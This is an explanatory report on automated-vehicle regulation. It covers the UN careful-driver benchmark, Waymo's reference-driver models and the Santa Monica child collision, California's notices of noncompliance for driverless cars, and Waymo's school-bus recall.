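The safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe within its operating limits. For a cut-in, the evidence might include simulations of thousands of combinations of speed and distance, track tests of a few of them and recordings from public roads. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, because a car that performs perfectly when every simulated driver behaves predictably may not do so on real roads.

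The safety management system covers the company's procedures, including those for finding hazards, checking software updates and assigning responsibility, throughout the driving system's life. UN News reports that it must be audited. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already required a safety management system and documents showing the absence of unreasonable risk, so part of this approach is familiar to European manufacturers.

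Once cars are on the road, manufacturers must monitor how they perform and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the draft's reporting system includes prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones and periodic reports on wider trends. It wanted similar American rules to require manufacturers to report miles driven as well. Ten crashes could be a good or a terrible record, depending on how far the fleet had travelled.

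Regulators are also looking for warning signs that appear before a crash. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on recordings from the same American project that Olleja and colleagues had used, this time with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous on this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Such a measure could reveal careless driving early, but it would miss some dangerous situations.

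### A careful driver as a "general concept"

Regulation 185 requires at least the safety level of a competent and careful human driver, and the UN working party has been writing guidance on what that means. Britain, whose own law uses nearly the same benchmark, proposed wording for the guidance in May 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking account of differences between countries.

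According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a revised proposal in July called the careful driver a "general concept" and a technology-neutral basis for comparison. Manufacturers could use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or a combination, and the guidance would not presume that any approach was better. Manufacturers using data on real drivers would have to select, process and interpret the data appropriately.

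Regulation 157 uses reference drivers for cut-ins. Under a behaviour-based approach, a company instead shows that its car does what careful drivers do, such as leaving space for a cyclist. The British safety principles are closer to this approach.

There are good reasons to allow both a reference driver and judgments of behaviour. A reference driver provides a clear test when another vehicle cuts in, but a braking formula can't determine whether a car should let a bus pull out. Behaviour is easier to judge in ordinary traffic, but a rule such as "keep a safe distance" doesn't establish whether the car could have stopped in time. National differences also matter, because drivers in one country may routinely force their way into gaps that drivers elsewhere would leave.

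This guidance is not yet final. The working party submitted a full version to the World Forum's November session and, in September, was planning for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The May draft was meant to support the requirements "without introducing new obligations" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), so the guidance can help an authority interpret the benchmark but is not meant to create a stricter one.

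### Does the benchmark still bind?

The choice of reference driver can change whether a crash counts as preventable. In the earlier example of a cut-in at 60 km/h, with a gap of 16 metres when the movement becomes perceptible, the hard-braking driver hits the other vehicle. A company that used this model could therefore call the same crash by its own car unpreventable. The anticipating driver has already started to react at that gap and avoids the crash, so by that standard the company's car should have avoided it too.

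A manufacturer therefore has an incentive to choose the human driver model that is easier to match. The July wording limits this by requiring the manufacturer to explain its choice, and an authority that has read Olleja and colleagues could ask why the company chose a model that brakes later than ordinary drivers. The authority can also examine the evidence behind the safety case, and the draft allowed for tests to confirm it. In countries that use type approval, a company that cannot defend its choice should not get permission to sell the car.

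The benchmark is binding, but mainly in the sense that a company must persuade an expert authority that its system meets it. Its strictness will depend on the authority's skill and willingness to refuse approval. Mutual recognition makes this more important, because a design approved in one country can be sold in others, and a company may prefer to apply where it expects the easiest questions. In January, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities in countries that receive approved vehicles. The British representative answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval.

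Regulation 185 has further gaps. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority might know what a car must do but have no agreed way to check it.

Some cars will also be hard to assess because of how they work. Japan raised the case of systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. When such a car brakes for a cyclist, an examiner may not be able to tell whether it recognised the cyclist or reacted to something else in view. The safety case for such a system will probably have to rely heavily on how the car behaves in many varied tests.

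Consumer Reports accepted the human comparison as a foundation but called it insufficient without objective criteria. It warned that a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. This criticism applies most strongly to the United States, which has no type approval. Consumer Reports asked for NHTSA or outside experts to assess safety cases independently.

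The UN benchmark currently has no legal force of its own in the United States. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with safety cases among the possible topics. Comments are due by July 2027.

Regulators could keep the flexible approach and still set some fixed minimums. Regulation 157 already does this for cut-ins, where the binding formula applies whichever model driver a manufacturer prefers. Regulators could add similar minimums for common dangers in towns, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, and leave the rest to the safety case. A new UN group will start work in The Hague on 7 December to revise both 2026 regulations, with draft proposals due by January 2029.

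### China's more detailed version

China supported the UN texts but is not relying on them alone. In January 2026 its representative told the working party that more remained to be done, and that China's corresponding national regulation was based on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these provisions were meant to fit China's own regulatory system. If the extra detail covers the comparison with a human driver as well as the technical requirements, it could leave manufacturers less freedom to define the careful driver in a way that suits them.

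## Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica

Companies can also use a reference driver model to defend a car after a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo responded that an attentive human driver would have hit her at more than twice the speed, based on its own model of a human driver. The model may predict a driver's reactions accurately, but it doesn't cover how fast a careful driver would have been going near a school.

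### Drop-off time on 24th Street

The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, the robotaxi, a Jaguar I-Pace, had just let a passenger out in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

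Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the robotaxi, and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She was crossing from its left, so she had almost got past it. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The NTSB records that she reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport, while the police reported no injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

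Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the same starting speed and reports that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB has not published an impact speed, so the 6 mph figure comes from Waymo alone.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. A car accelerating gently can go from 15 to 17 mph in less than that distance, so the published figures do not show that the robotaxi broke the 15 mph limit.

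NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the vehicle that hid the girl as a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB places it in the queue. NHTSA also lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all possible warnings before the girl appeared.

### How Waymo's model driver reacts

Waymo said that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Because energy rises with the square of speed, a car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy it has at 6 mph. If the claim is right, the robotaxi's reaction spared her a much harder blow. The Robot Report said the claim was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. Waymo's statement also omits how far away the girl was when she came into view and what reaction time it assumed for the human driver.

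According to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), the figure came from NIEON, the model Waymo had used for several years. NIEON is short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, meaning one who is sober, awake and already looking at the danger.

Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, explain how the model calculates when such a driver reacts. They reject fixed reaction times, such as the one in the UN cut-in model. Studies of drivers behind a braking vehicle had found average reaction times from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the vehicles when the braking began explained most of the variation.

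Their alternative starts from what the driver expects. A driver expects the car in front to brake for a red light, and so has little to react to when it does. If the same car brakes on a clear road, its brake lights and growing size in the windscreen are evidence against what the driver expected. This evidence builds up until the driver abandons the old belief and brakes or swerves. Drivers therefore react faster when a surprise is sudden than when it is gradual. On 24th Street, the driver would presumably have expected the lane to stay clear, and reaction time would have been measured from when the girl began to emerge from behind the Suburban.

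People mark when surprising evidence starts and stops building up in each event, following rules for that type of conflict. A statistical model then estimates a reaction time from that interval. Engström and colleagues fitted their model to real crashes and near-crashes from the American project whose data Olleja and colleagues later used to test the UN models.

In the 2022 version of NIEON, braking builds up over a little less than 0.3 seconds until the car is slowing by 8.3 metres per second each second. Waymo also simulates braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right. Slides by Victor (2021) state that the best of the three outcomes counts. This favours the modelled driver, since a real driver gets only one attempt. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) acknowledges that nobody drives with the constant attention NIEON assumes, so NIEON is a demanding standard on reactions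 alone.

### An earlier test on fatal crashes

Waymo had tested its software against NIEON in 2022. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing why Waymo wanted the reconstructions. After exclusions, 72 crashes remained, and the researchers replaced 91 of the drivers involved with the software.

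Fifty-two of those drivers had made the surprising move that led to the crash, and the software avoided a crash every time it replaced one of them. The other 39 had been responding to someone else's move. In three of those cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and the car could do nothing to prevent it. In 20, the software avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a car that was about to turn. The remaining 16 cases required hard braking or swerving, and the researchers used NIEON only for these.

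| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software did better than NIEON, mainly because it reacted earlier, but it avoided only two more crashes, both at intersections. In the seven emergencies that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on conflicts, both avoided every crash. The study therefore supports the claim that Waymo's software can react faster than an attentive person, but it provides little evidence that the software has an advantage when a child runs out. The study also tested software from 2022, well before the Santa Monica crash.

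All four researchers worked for Waymo. They compared the software with the NIEON model, but did not test whether real attentive drivers would have done what the model did in those 16 emergencies. The evidence that NIEON resembles people comes mainly from the recorded driving used to set its reaction times and manoeuvres.

### The speed the model inherits

NIEON starts with the speed and position of Waymo's car at the moment the conflict begins. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to separate the reaction from everything before it. They stated that the model does not cover "managing occlusions", which means allowing for what a driver can't see, such as a child behind a tall vehicle. Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" therefore included the car's speed of 17 mph.

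In one of the Chandler crashes, for example, the human driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned across the road. NIEON, the simulated attentive driver, drove at the limit because Waymo's software did, and it could not slow down enough before the impact. Its risk of serious injury was slightly higher than that of the human driver in the original crash.

A rough calculation shows how much the starting speed matters in the Santa Monica collision. It assumes that a human driver takes one second to react, then brakes in a straight line as NIEON does on a dry, level road. On these assumptions, a driver who starts at 17 mph and hits the girl at 14 mph must have been about 9.7 metres away when she appeared. The table keeps that distance and the one-second reaction and changes only the starting speed.

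| Starting speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total to stop | Result at 9.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 7.6 m | 4.5 m | 12.1 m | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 12 mph | 5.4 m | 2.4 m | 7.8 m | Stops 1.9 m short |
| 8 mph | 3.6 m | 1.2 m | 4.8 m | Stops 4.9 m short |

In Waymo's account, an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at 14 mph. If that driver had been going 12 mph before braking, the car would have stopped before reaching her. This result hardly depends on the assumed reaction time. If the reaction time were half a second instead of one second, the girl would have to have been closer, about 5.9 metres away, for the car to hit her at 14 mph, and a driver going 12 mph would still have stopped 0.8 metres short. A driver might react a little later at a lower speed because the danger is less urgent, but a driver with a one-second reaction time could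 react about a third of a second later and still stop in time.

Smaller differences in speed matter too. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone the car had just left, the one-second driver would have hit her at about 7 mph, close to the speed Waymo reports for its own car, although this result is more sensitive to the assumed reaction time. If the robotaxi braked as NIEON does, its advantage over the hypothetical human driver was equivalent to reacting about a quarter of a second sooner. Approaching 2 mph slower could have reduced the impact speed by almost as much.

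### Would a careful driver have slowed down?

Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* uses this collision to argue that calling such a crash unavoidable is unconvincing once one considers how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risks at the scene. *Better Than Whom?*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, applies Koopman's standard to 24th Street, where the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the children were all reasons to slow down in advance.

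Waymo has a reasonable defence. The car was already 8 mph under the posted limit, and a robotaxi that drove very slowly past every queue of traffic would be a nuisance. Comparing the car with a human driver at the same speed is also the right way to test reactions alone. In the Chandler study, the software avoided more crashes by acting early than by emergency manoeuvres, so Waymo can fairly say that its cars do anticipate hazards.

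Waymo's strongest reply is probably the record of its whole fleet, because a crash rate also reflects the crashes that cars avoid by slowing down early enough. Waymo reports 92 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes than average human drivers over the same distance. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records contained only one earlier case of a Waymo car making contact with a child.

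These figures make it unlikely that the cars are generally careless around pedestrians. But they compare the cars with average drivers on all kinds of streets, so they cannot show whether the cars pass schools too fast at drop-off time.

On the evidence so far, Koopman has the better argument about this street. The robotaxi had just dropped a passenger at the school gate, so the school was easy to anticipate. Driving 100 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 takes five or six seconds longer, a short delay given the risk to children getting out of a line of cars. Measurements of how fast attentive drivers pass the school at that hour would make the case firmer. If most of them also drive at 17 mph, Waymo could say that its car drove as they do, though that alone would not make the speed careful.

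### A model that can anticipate

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo says ReD can represent a driver who anticipates and avoids a risk, as well as one who reacts at the last second. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who created the theory ReD is based on, called the research "a remarkable piece of work". Waymo's announcement did not include a new estimate for the Santa Monica collision.

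*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind ReD. The simulated driver repeatedly predicts how the next few seconds might unfold. It gives higher ratings to futures in which it keeps its speed, stays in its lane, avoids harsh braking and leaves a safe margin. It switches plans when the current one has been rated poorly enough for long enough.

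The researchers tested the model in three situations: a vehicle ahead brakes, an oncoming vehicle crosses into the driver's lane, and a vehicle turns out of a side road without giving way. In one version of the oncoming-vehicle test, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of its runs. This similarity is a good sign because the model is meant to reproduce human behaviour. The researchers had adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two situations but did not change them for the third.

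None of the three situations involved a pedestrian, let alone a child hidden behind a parked or queuing vehicle. The model also requires a preferred speed as an input, which in the braking test was the driver's starting speed. Anyone who used ReD to judge the Santa Monica crash would still have to decide how fast a careful driver would want to go past a school. If they entered 17 mph because the robotaxi was doing 17 mph, much of the problem with NIEON would remain.

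### Two federal investigations

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January 2026, five days after the crash. It covers Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, which NHTSA estimated was in 3,067 vehicles. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was near a school at drop-off time and children were present. It also planned to examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it obeys the speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. NIEON can't be used to assess most of these issues.

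NHTSA later asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars recognise children and groups of children, and how many times each car has driven through a school zone. The last figure would help show how often collisions happen relative to those trips. NHTSA also asked for video of the 30 seconds before contact, which should show the approach as well as the braking. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

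The NTSB is conducting a separate investigation to establish the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. Both investigations were still open in June 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since then.

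## Traffic violations without a driver: California's notices of noncompliance

Federal agencies investigated the Santa Monica collision because a car had hit a child. When a driverless car breaks a traffic rule and hits nobody, the local police are usually responsible for enforcement. Until July 2026, police in California could do very little about such violations.

On a Friday night in September 2025, Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and another police officer were looking for impaired drivers in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco. They were talking about how Waymo's cars had started to drive more like humans when a Waymo on the other side of the junction made a U-turn. They saw a no-U-turn sign and put their lights on, and the car pulled over. As the other officer approached the driver's window, it rolled down and a Waymo operator spoke through a speaker. Smithmatungol described the stop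 in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025).

San Bruno police stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but issued no citation because there was no driver to cite, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025). Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (2025) repeated the department's online remark that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

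### Why the police had nobody to cite

California law required officers to issue tickets for moving violations, such as illegal turns and speeding, to a driver or operator. Parking tickets did not require a driver, because a city can send one to a vehicle's owner without knowing who parked it. AutoSpies (2026) reports that parking tickets were the only tickets police could give to driverless cars.

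California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of a car with an empty driver's seat as the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage", according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). But that definition applies only within the code's division on autonomous vehicles, and the ordinary traffic rules are elsewhere. Even if the San Bruno officers had used the definition, they would have had to work out whether the operator was a passenger who had pressed a start button, a Waymo employee or the company itself.

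Waymo had nevertheless assured the state that its cars could follow the rules. Since 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies seeking a deployment permit, which they need to charge passengers, to certify that their cars can comply with all the rules of the road. The certification concerns what the system can do, so one illegal U-turn would not prove it false. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes this requirement, which the DMV could enforce only by suspending or revoking the permit.

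In response to a single U-turn, the DMV could either take every Waymo in California off the road or do nothing. It had already found a full shutdown too blunt in August 2023, when cars belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company funded by General Motors, blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the service down and had no power to order a smaller fleet, so it persuaded Cruise to halve the fleet voluntarily.

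### From the officer's form to the DMV

Assembly Bill 1777, which California enacted in 2024, created the notice of noncompliance. A police officer can issue one to the manufacturer after seeing a car break a state traffic law or a local traffic ordinance while it is driving itself. The bill left the procedure to the DMV, which adopted its regulations on 28 April 2026, and police could use the notices from 1 July. The bill did not allow notices until the DMV had issued its regulations, so the 1 January starting date that appears in one place in the Assembly committee's paper cannot be right.

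If the San Bruno officers saw the same U-turn today, under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* they would stop the car, give their names and department, and fill in a form with the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate. They would also have to confirm that the car was driving itself, perhaps by checking the indicator required in the cabin of every such car. According to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), they could tell the remote operator that a notice was coming. They would then leave the form with the car's registration and insurance papers.

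Waymo would have 72 hours from receiving the notice to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officers had marked it for priority review. Officers can ask for priority when the driving gave them reason to believe it put others at risk of injury. A U-turn would probably qualify if it forced an oncoming car to brake hard, but probably not if it was slow and the street was empty.

When officers see a violation but cannot stop the car, for example because they are on their way to an emergency, they must send copies of the notice to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours. After a traffic stop, they do not have to send the DMV anything. The California Assembly Transportation Committee noticed this gap and added that it was unclear how police could check that a company had passed a notice on to the DMV. A company that withholds one risks losing its permit, but the DMV may never learn that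 the notice existed. The company's deadline for passing on a notice is also unclear when the car is empty, since the company might "receive" the form when the officer puts it in the car or only when an employee finds it. The state could solve both problems by having officers send the DMV a copy every time.

Once it has the notice, the DMV can demand much better evidence than an ordinary driver could give a traffic court, including the car's speed, the braking and steering commands, and camera footage marked with the objects the car was tracking. It can also issue a Preliminary Information Notice, which may require the company to identify every incident of the same type, give the software version and explain what it has done to prevent a repeat. A credible report from the public can prompt one of these requests, so the DMV could investigate a video posted online even if no officer saw the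 violation.

The manufacturer can dispute what the officer alleges, and a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe. Neither the bill nor the regulations provide a hearing for disputes over a notice, presumably because the notice carries no penalty of its own.

### The same rules, with different consequences

News outlets often call the notices tickets, as in KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. A Waymo has to obey a no-U-turn sign just as a human driver does, but the consequences of a notice are quite different from those of a ticket.

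| | Ticket for a human driver | Notice of noncompliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | The driver | The manufacturer |
| Fine | Yes | No |
| Points on a licence | Yes | No |
| After repeated violations | The driver can lose their licence | The DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit |
| Who is affected | One driver | Part or all of a fleet |

DeGeurin writes that human drivers and driverless cars exist in "two different legal realities". For example, California's regulations require anyone who drives one of these cars remotely to have no negligent-operator points on their licence, but the software that drives it the rest of the time cannot be given points.

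The DMV can now restrict a service without closing it. It can reduce the number of cars, exclude an area or type of road, limit operation to certain hours or weather, or require a human test driver on board. Under the permit rules, the DMV normally gives a company 30 days' written notice of a restriction, but it can impose one immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must show with data that it has dealt with the problem.

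No set number of notices leads to any of these sanctions. According to KTVU, the DMV said that repeated or severe noncompliance may bring "incremental enforcement actions", up to the loss of a permit. The Assembly committee found it unclear what action, if any, the DMV would take over a notice. According to the law firm Covington, the DMV can revoke a permit if a company's cars pose an "unreasonable risk", but the regulations do not define the term. A human driver can look up what another ticket would cost, but neither Waymo nor the public can know whether the company's tenth notice would bring a harsher response than its first.

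The DMV does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued since July, or announced a sanction based on one. It used its new powers to restrict Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November 2026, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The role of notices in its decisions is still unknown.

As with crashes, a published count of notices would be hard to interpret without the miles driven, which companies must now report to the DMV every quarter. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. If its cars had broken a rule once every 10,000 miles, they would have committed about 6,000 violations, and officers would have seen only a small share of them. Comparing the rate of notices with the rate of human tickets would be even harder. Officers may be less willing to stop a car when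 the stop cannot lead to a fine, or more willing because a robotaxi is conspicuous.

### Punishing one act or correcting a fleet

The argument for California's approach is that cars in a fleet share software, so if one Waymo makes an illegal U-turn because it misread a sign, others may do the same. In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, DMV spokesperson Groveman said that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". The Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), who wrote the bill, expected that enough notices would let the DMV track safety and adjust permits. The DMV can ask Waymo to find other illegal U-turns and show that it has fixed the cause, which a fine for a single U-turn would not require.

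Fines have the advantage of not depending on a regulator's willingness to act. An officer writes the ticket, and the driver pays a known amount unless a court disagrees. To sanction a permit, the DMV must decide that a pattern of violations is serious enough to justify disrupting a service that provides more than a million passenger trips a month in California. Before 2026 it had acted against only two companies, Cruise and the Chinese-backed developer Pony.ai. Its new sanctions are milder and so easier to use, but a company could still receive many minor notices before the DMV acted.

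San Francisco's parking tickets offer some evidence of how a robotaxi company responds to fines. Waymo received 589 in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 by 19 July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports $957,008 in fines since January 2025. All of the tickets were for parking, although the headline of Herger (2026), *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, uses the term "traffic tickets", so they don't show whether the cars obey red lights or give way to pedestrians.

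The average fine was about $115. In *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites*, a blog post hostile to Waymo, Ottenheimer (2026) calculates that the fines now cost about $1.96 per car per day, less than parking in a nearby garage. He also estimates that the yearly number of tickets per car rose from 5.2 in 2025 to 6.3 in 2026. These estimates rely on approximate fleet sizes, but the fines have clearly not stopped the illegal parking.

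Herger defends Waymo by arguing that San Francisco has so little free kerb space that a robotaxi can hardly stop legally without making passengers walk too far. This may well be true. It also fits Ottenheimer's view that Waymo treats the fines as a cost of business, since a company has most reason to pay them where stopping legally is least convenient. The tickets are concentrated in a few places. Waymo's cars received 577 of them at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf, where moving the pick-up point might have prevented hundreds. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) suggests a similar pattern in Texas. When a fleet keeps making the same mistake, an order to change the software or the pick-up point is likely to achieve more than another $115 fine.

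Much larger fines might work better, and California will soon try them for robotaxis that block first responders. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has required companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of a request from emergency officials. According to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026), a further law will penalise companies whose robotaxis do this for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $10,000.

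Texas and Arizona law both specify whom police can cite when a car has no driver. Under the Texas Transportation Code, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the operator under traffic law, even when the owner is not in the car. Arizona law lets police cite the company responsible for a driverless car. Under either rule, the San Bruno officers would have had someone to ticket.

Naming someone on a ticket does not correct the driving, though. In June 2024 a Phoenix officer stopped a Waymo that had been driving in an oncoming lane, according to The Verge's *Police pulled over a Waymo car for driving in the oncoming lane*. Waymo told the police that the car had moved there after encountering "inconsistent" construction signs. A fine would punish that error, but any other Waymo that came to those signs might repeat it. Texas has since supplemented tickets with new requirements for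 licensing, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

California would do better to use both fines and permit restrictions. A modest automatic fine for each confirmed violation would give companies a reason to prevent offences too minor to justify restricting a permit. The DMV could then reserve its permit powers for faults that recur or endanger people.

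### Rules that people bend

Treating a car like a human driver becomes awkward where human drivers routinely break the rule. In The Wall Street Journal's article, a woman who grew up in San Francisco admits to "California rolling stops", slowing down at a stop sign without quite stopping. She says she does it only when it is safe, but she does not entirely trust Waymo's cars to judge the risk. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

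In February 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when it detected nobody nearby. Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes caused by the feature, and removed it with a software update. The software only assisted the driver, so police could have ticketed the person behind the wheel for each rolling stop. But the recall treated the feature as a product defect, even without a known crash.

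The argument for letting self-driving cars drive as people do is reasonable in general but weak for stop signs, because the sign warns the driver behind to expect a stop. Elsewhere, other drivers expect some flexibility, and a car that follows every rule exactly can surprise them. The California Assembly Transportation Committee cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. Unexpected stops may have contributed to some of these.

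The number of cars also matters. A person who rolls through a stop sign takes responsibility for a judgment about one junction, while a company that programs rolling stops makes that judgment in advance for every junction its cars will encounter. If each of the roughly 1,200 Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area rolled through 50 stop signs a day, together they would commit 60,000 violations daily. With that many violations, even a very small chance of missing a cyclist in the dark would eventually lead to an injury.

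California's regulations hold self-driving cars to the written traffic rules, as does the British draft, which adds the Highway Code. A manufacturer must certify that it has designed its system to comply with the Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except when breaking a rule is necessary to make the car's occupants or other road users safer. A Waymo could therefore cross a double yellow line to avoid a child. The exception would not normally cover a rolling stop, because saving a few seconds doesn't make anyone safer. If legislators decided that rolling through an empty junction was harmless, they could legalise it for everyone, and companies would have to update their software by the date the change took effect.

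Some of Waymo's own choices are harder to fit within the exception. According to *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, Waymo says its cars follow the law but sometimes have to make "common-sense trade-offs". For example, a car might cross a double yellow line for a moment so that it does not hold up the vehicles behind it. The exception probably does not cover every such case, because keeping traffic moving is a matter of convenience unless the blockage itself creates a danger. Still, most people would cross the line to get around a parked delivery van, and few officers would object.

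A notice of noncompliance could help settle these cases, because the DMV can ask Waymo for the footage and steering commands and check whether the car crossed the line to avoid a danger or just to avoid a delay. A human driver who crosses the line can only tell the officer that there was a good reason.

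## Waymo at school buses and in construction zones

California restricted Waymo's driving on freeways after Waymo's cars drove into closed work zones, received a software fix and then did it again. A similar series of violations had begun a year earlier at school buses in Texas and Georgia. Neither series is known to have caused a collision, so crash counts would not include them.

### Twelve citations in seven weeks

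In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished. Georgia has a similar law. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. It paused, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove away past the stop arm. A news report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) states that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had very likely already happened.

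By late November, Austin's school district had counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defect investigations. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the district's letter about one car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. The company designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Driving on would help a city bus trying to pull out,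 but it is illegal and dangerous when children are crossing.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in these incidents. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its next regular update, and it installed the fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. On 10 December, more than three weeks after it had finished updating the fleet, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

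Five of Austin's 19 violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the school district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars did not receive the update until 17 November, so these violations do not prove that it failed. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving and leaving. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at school buses.

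### What a federal recall tests

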